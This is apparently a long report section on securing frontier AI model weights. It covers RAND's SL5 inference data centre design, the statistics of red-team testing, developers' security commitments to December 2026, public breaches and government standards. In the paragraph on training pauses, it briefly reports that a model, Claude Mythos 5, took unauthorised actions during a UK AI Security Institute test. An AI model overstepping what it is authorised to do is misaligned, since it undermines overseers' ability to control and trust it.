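Testing shows only that a circuit behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried. A 64-bit message field has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof covers every value because it is derived from how the circuit works.

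The release circuit's allowance makes a simple example. The engineer wants to prove that total output never exceeds the daily allowance. The total starts at zero, and the circuit releases an answer only if:

total so far + size of this answer ≤ daily allowance

A release therefore cannot take the total over the allowance. Since the total starts within the allowance and no other step can take it over either, it always stays within it. A real proof must also deal with simultaneous messages, power failures, and counters that return to zero when they run out of digits.

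RAND recommends formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance and for the rules governing communication between partitions. This is much more realistic than verifying the whole data centre. The 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating system core, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Such proofs now require much less work because of AI tools, but a general-purpose operating system has tens of millions of lines, and a buyer cannot even read most accelerator firmware.

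A proof also covers only the property the engineer chose to prove. Nobody knows how to write a complete mathematical rule that separates an ordinary answer from one with a few bits of the weights hidden in its wording. The outbound allowance limits the damage from this kind of leak but cannot prevent it. A proof about a circuit's logic does not cover stray radio signals, or a factory that made a different circuit from the one in the drawings.

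### From concept to circuit

RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". Designers decide what the site is for and which losses it must prevent before they choose any equipment, and they include only the features needed for that purpose. In most companies, engineers instead start with standard servers and add security controls.

Comer and Young's slides from March 2026 describe a similar process but do not name RAND's design. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that treats an accident or a theft as a failure to control a system properly. Comer spent 12 years supporting US government cyber operations, including eight as an Air Force cyber officer, according to his RAND staff profile.

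The designers first listed the steps in the site's work and drew a generic layout, then removed every step and feature they could. Next they defined how each controller (any part or person that directs another) must behave. They repeated this process in increasing detail.

The release circuit can illustrate how designers turn a general aim into hardware. The loss to prevent is the theft of the weights, and the controller is whatever triggers the release of an answer. It could do harm by releasing too much data or by releasing an answer that is never recorded. The designers therefore write two rules simple enough to build into a circuit: stop at the allowance, and release nothing until the log has stored a copy.

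The second rule conflicts with putting the log on the far side of a diode, because the log then cannot confirm that it stored anything. The designers could put a second recorder on the near side, which an intruder might reach, or accept that some answers may leave without a confirmed record. Finding this conflict on paper costs far less than finding it after buying the equipment.

Comer and Young chose fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and a site that tolerates delays and interruptions. They report that the method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months and resolved arguments between security specialists, though these are the designers' own impressions. They also found that the method needs subject experts and a trained facilitator.

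### Limits of the design

RAND's design suits only a few uses, such as national security and emergency response, because its software is fixed, its connectivity is limited and entry is restricted. An intelligence analyst can submit a batch of documents in the evening and wait until morning for the results, but a popular chatbot's users can't wait that long. An emergency team might also struggle if the site worked only intermittently.

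Fixed software also makes it harder to keep up with new models, because a new model may need different calculations and therefore new code that someone has to check. If a developer released a model every 13 weeks and the checks took six, the site would have the newest model for only seven of every 13 weeks. Developers could shorten the checks by keeping the same architecture across models, but they would have less freedom to improve it.

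Restricting entry delays repairs. At the fault rate seen in Llama 3's training, a site with 1,000 accelerators would have about 11 hardware faults a month. If technicians came only once a month and each fault disabled a different server of eight accelerators, 88 accelerators could be out of service by the next visit. The owner could install spare servers in advance, which would raise the cost by almost a tenth, but fewer people would need to go near the weights.

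### Whether the technology is proven

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. Its newer view that proven technology is enough for these sites is compatible with that if it applies only to a system with a much narrower purpose. The 2024 benchmark had to work for training, research and public services, while the new design serves a few users who can tolerate delays and runs software that rarely changes.

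Designers have good reason to be confident in several of the parts. Nuclear plants and classified networks have used data diodes for years, builders know how to construct SCIFs, and engineers have formally verified small systems. Fixed software also makes weaknesses in accelerators harder to exploit. An attacker must take control of a host before misusing signed operations to copy out the weights, and the site has few routes to one.

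Other work suggests that important parts still need development. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which projects would do most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper appeared only a month before the data centre design, and several of its authors work at RAND. A guarded site might be able to rely on its walls and staff instead of the tamper-proof module, but its owner would still have to trust accelerators whose firmware outsiders cannot fully inspect.

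Since RAND also calls for prototypes, its claim is best read to mean that no scientific breakthrough is needed. Tests are still needed to show whether the parts work together and how much the system would cost.

### Proposals for government test sites

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to build test sites as well. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. These centres are independent organisations that do long-term research for the government, and RAND runs several of them. A government site could give testers access to classified attack methods, which would be hard to arrange at a private prototype.

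IFP also proposes a consortium of government and industry to set up hardware testbeds and a "fully verifiable data center", where outsiders could confirm, for example, that no one is carrying out a training run that an international agreement forbids. Secure and verifiable data centres both need trustworthy records of what their chips ran. However, every sensor an inspector installs could also leak secrets, so a prototype designed to be both secure and verifiable would be a useful test of whether the two aims conflict.

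### The projects compared

The Task Force's row assumes that its prototype will follow its own draft standard.

| Project | Target level | Work | Network | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's inference data centre | SL5 | Running trained models only | Partitions joined by data diodes | Restricted entry | Published design |
| SL5 Task Force prototype | SL5 | Training, research and internal use | Air-gapped, with weight enclaves | Vetted custodians who escort others | Mock sites in progress, prototype planned |
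| Intelligence Security Laboratories' cluster | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | In development |
| Sandia's Kingfisher | Not on RAND's scale | Developing models on laboratory data | Not announced | Weapons laboratory staff | Four of eight planned computers installed |

### Results that would count as evidence

As of early December 2026, none of the secure data centre projects appears to have published a red-team result, a measured slowdown or a cost per accelerator. Any of these would make a prototype much more persuasive.

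A claim that a facility survived a red team means little unless the owner also reports the team's size, time, budget, starting access and tools. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from such specifications. The paper discloses this, and the ranking came from the experts consulted.

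Even a good specification leaves a statistical problem. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After four failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. At the full OC4 budget of $10 million each, 59 attacks would cost $590 million.

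Testers can learn more from each attempt by starting inside the system. In 2015 a red team tried to take over an unmanned helicopter after engineers had rebuilt part of its software with formally verified components, including seL4. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had six weeks and began with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, but could not break into the rest. The owner of an inference data centre could run a similar test by loading worthless weights, giving testers full control of the hosts and measuring how much of the file they could get out. If the defence clearly failed, the owner would know which layer to repair. Stopping the testers would be evidence only for the security of that layer.

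Measuring a slowdown requires enough tasks to separate the effect of the air gap from ordinary variation. For an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common approximation is:

tasks in each group ≈ 16 × (typical variation ÷ slowdown)²

Research tasks vary widely in length. If the typical variation is 50% of the average time, 16 tasks in each group are enough to detect a 50% slowdown, but detecting a 10% slowdown takes about 400. A small prototype could therefore show fairly quickly whether an air gap slows research severely, but not whether researchers lose five weeks a year or almost no time.

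The experimenters also need to time the work instead of asking people how it went. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI tools from early that year. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Researchers on an isolated network could misjudge its effect on their speed just as badly, in either direction.

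For cost, the useful figure is the extra expense compared with an ordinary site:

extra cost per accelerator = (cost of secure site − cost of ordinary site) ÷ number of accelerators

A small prototype can make the security cost per accelerator look much higher than it would be at full scale. Keeping two custodians in a data hall day and night takes about 10.5 full-time staff. At an illustrative $200,000 each, that costs $2.1 million a year, or about $131,000 per accelerator at a site with 16, $2,100 at a site with 1,000, and $21 at a site with 100,000. The total cost of shielded racks and inspections of new parts, however, grows with the number of machines. A prototype's owner would therefore need to publish the fixed and growing costs separately before a developer could estimate the price of a full-scale site.

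## Company commitments and government standards, to December 2026

No leading AI developer has publicly claimed to protect its weights at SL4. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend that the whole industry protect some future models at SL4, but neither promises to reach that level alone. Existing public standards either stop below SL4 or are still drafts.

### What Anthropic promised and then changed

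Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic activated ASL-3, the third of the policy's AI Safety Levels, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls, among them two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the programs allowed to run, and the early limits on outgoing data.

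Anthropic's ASL-3 security was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the broad, untargeted hacking campaigns that some states run, but not against states that specifically target the company. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so in this respect Anthropic aimed below SL3 as well as SL4.

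The company changed its approach in February 2026. The earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, lists the company's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

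- A model that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.
- A model that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress.

For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. For the research case, it plans experimental security projects and close monitoring of all its critical development work. It also promises that, if it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay development until it has a strong safety case. That condition may rarely apply, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

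There is a reasonable argument for treating SL4 as an industry-wide goal. If three developers have similar models and only one reaches SL4, a state can steal from the other two. The argument is weaker for a model well ahead of the others, because a thief can get it from only one place. The blogger thezvi also objects, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is presumably not keeping it safe.

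Anthropic could need SL4, by its own recommendation, before it finishes its planned security improvements, which it does not claim will reach SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, the company says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal, to complete a strong majority of the improvements, has a target date of 1 July 2027.

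### Anthropic's trial of isolated networks

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, describes a plan from February 2026 for a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections called "green lines", and matching physical security. In May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

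By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. The prototypes did not have physical security to match, so Anthropic can use them to test the working methods of a secure site but not its resistance to spies. It plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future", and has begun adding other controls from the project to its ordinary systems. It does not appear to have published the productivity results, which would be useful to other developers.

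A related project checks that answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether someone had secretly altered or replaced a model. To build it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have so far revealed one harmless glitch.

### The other four developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind says that the benefit of these security measures to society depends on other developers adopting similar ones.

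OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Models that reach High need security measures such as layered defences, strict access control and independent audits, but the framework does not tie these to a RAND level. For Critical models, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. It also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI's practice may be stricter than its framework. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had isolated some of its technology on offline computers, added fingerprint checks to some rooms and blocked outgoing connections unless someone approved them.

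Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would limit access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts and protect it against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta wide discretion, since much of what RAND calls for at SL4 would be a heavy commercial burden. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promises enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker. This does not cover the state attackers that distinguish SL4 from SL3.

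State hackers can also read these frameworks, so a company has some reason to promise less security than it provides. But the frameworks give customers and governments no reason to assume that any of the five companies could stop an OC4 operation.

### The training run delayed in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

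Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks earlier in the year after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Both pauses followed problems with the models' behaviour, and neither company reported a theft of weights.

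The November delay is good evidence that a developer will give up some speed for security even when no law requires it. Six weeks is enough time for quick measures, such as removing old copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access and improving monitoring, but far too short to build a shielded hall or change a chip. The passage announcing the delay gives no target security level and no test that the defences must pass before training begins. If training starts in January, the new weights will exist for about six months before the July deadline for the company's wider security improvements.

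*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where readers asked whether anyone could verify it. One suggested that the company might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but relying on employees to speak up is a weak substitute for inspection.

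### Estimates of actual security, and known breaches

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and added that some seemed to be well below that range. This appears to be the only public industry-wide estimate that uses RAND's levels, and it is now 19 months old. Developers have probably improved since then, but attackers have gained much better AI tools, and a company can add defences and still fall behind the attackers it faces.

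Thiergart also said that SL5, unlike SL4 and lower levels, would require developers and the government to work together. If that is right, a developer could reach SL4 with its own money and staff, although it would still need its chipmaker's help with firmware.

No leading developer appears to have confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a closed model from its own systems. The known incidents are less serious but show several ways in:

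- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.
- In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had shared with approved researchers.
- In 2025 an xAI employee left an access key in public code for about two months. It allowed anyone who found it to query unreleased and private models, though not to download them.
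- In November 2025 an intruder stole the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used.
- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging mistake.

None of these incidents required anything close to the resources of an OC4 team, and neither did the case of the Google engineer who pasted trade secrets into a notes app. These are also only the incidents that became public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it, and the CIA took about a year to discover the theft of its hacking tools. So the lack of a confirmed model theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

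### How little outsiders can check

Visitors to a data centre can see its fences and guards, but only someone with access to the company's systems can answer the important questions for SL4, which are about permissions, firmware, outbound limits and how many copies of the weights exist. Anthropic publishes more than most developers, but its public roadmap omits details that could help an attacker. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

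The policy requires some outside checks. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed its own main procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must give outside experts an almost unredacted version if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk. These experts cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticism. The arrangement is promising, but under the policy the experts should have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, with no mention of experience in breaking into buildings or networks. A developer that wanted to prove it had reached SL4 would also need reviewers with break-in experience.

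California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by accurately describing modest measures.

### Public standards and where they stop

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Its goal was for the sites that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which is closer to SL5 than to SL4. The plan did not include the standards or require private developers to meet them.

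NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, user access and management, and compares each with its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer. For example, an AI data centre's access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it accepts requests from the public and exchanges data with outside systems. The draft suggests that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

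The draft of SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, staff and the supply chain to a related project. SL4 differs most from ordinary good practice in those areas, so an operator could follow all the draft's advice and still be far from SL4. The draft studies threats and possible solutions in preparation for later guidelines, so an inspector could not use it as a checklist. Legally, NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve, so the military sites in the Action Plan may follow different rules.

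NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a two-day online workshop in July to collect views on future standards. The agenda (NIST 2026) included talks on RAND's SL3 standard and the draft SL5 standard, and one by Bennett Tomlinson on a government framework for a data centre security standard. RAND's SL3 standard is designed to stop short of SL4, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent standard for SL4, so a developer that wants to reach that level has to work from RAND's 2024 list or borrow parts of the SL5 draft.

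The Foundation for American Innovation's February 2026 gap analysis helps explain why widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, are a poor fit for a data centre that trains frontier models and has a single owner. These standards assume that a company can inspect traffic between parts of its network, which may be impossible in a training cluster because the accelerators exchange so much data. They also don't treat checkpoints as especially sensitive, although each is a complete copy of the model.

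The analysis recommends treating the management network as the most privileged part of the site, because someone who controls it can change the firmware of many machines at once. It also calls for plans for incidents specific to AI, such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. These plans have to account for the cost of stopping work. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator per hour, shutting down a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for one day to investigate an alarm would waste $4.8 million, so managers will be tempted to wait if they have not agreed in advance when to stop.

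Following this advice would improve security at most data centres but would not bring them to SL4. The advice starts from NIST controls that roughly correspond to one item on RAND's much longer SL4 list.

### What the state could do

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to strengthen developers' security. The researchers studied existing rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements.

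| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Approval required for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Developers can adopt voluntary standards quickly and adjust them to how they work. The government can also offer things that companies can't buy, such as intelligence on foreign hackers, tests by its own red teams and help with vetting staff. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* already invites companies to work with it on securing AI systems. The main drawback is uneven protection, because the developers that most need to improve can decline to take part.

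Industry certification works better when someone can punish companies that fail. The payment card industry can enforce its security rules because a shop that breaks them can lose the ability to take cards. AI has no obvious enforcer yet, although insurers, cloud companies or large customers could become one by requiring certification.

A government can refuse to buy AI services from insecure developers without a new law. NIST's advice could become a requirement for companies this way. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that earlier voluntary NIST publications became contract requirements, and says the final version of SP 800-239 may too.

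However, Mitch and colleagues note that the rules would apply only to developers that want federal business, and that very strict rules could drive those developers away. A developer could also build a small, secure site for its government customers and keep its best unreleased model in an ordinary cluster. A useful contract would therefore have to cover every site that holds the weights.

Thiergart and rebuilding.tech have proposed attaching security conditions to electricity or building permits. This would reach developers that do not sell to the government, because every large site needs power. But officials grant a connection only once, and security can decline afterwards. A regulator might never cut the power to a working data centre, because the penalty is so drastic. Fines, or a discount that the company loses if it fails an inspection, would be more credible threats.

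**Mandatory rules** would apply to all high-risk developers, which would remove the disadvantage of moving before domestic rivals. Mitch and colleagues describe a new institute in the Department of Commerce that could inspect sites, run its own break-in tests, impose rising fines and suspend operations. Of the four approaches, they rate only mandatory rules as having strong potential to protect against states.

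It is also the most burdensome. Strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar limits. Congress would have to pass a law and keep it in force, but it let the security programme for high-risk chemical plants, one of RAND's case studies, lapse in July 2023.

Some in the industry support mandatory rules. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure and that Congress let the executive branch set minimum security standards for it.

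The European Union's AI Act already legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice calls for protection against insiders and non-state attackers, which is roughly SL3. A legislature that wanted to require SL4 would first need a standard that inspectors could apply, and none exists yet.

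**Government-run sites**, such as the national SL5 facilities in Nevo's plan, are not among RAND's four approaches. From its first day, a government site could have armed guards, cleared staff, NSA-approved encryption and warnings based on secret intelligence. It would also have an inspector who does not work for the developer.

Nevo put the cost of full-scale sites at tens of billions of dollars, and clearance rules would exclude many of the people who build the models. A government site also protects only the models inside it, so a state could steal a model trained in the developer's own data centre before it was moved to the government's. Government sites would therefore suit models for military and intelligence work, or an emergency, better than the everyday research of several competing companies.
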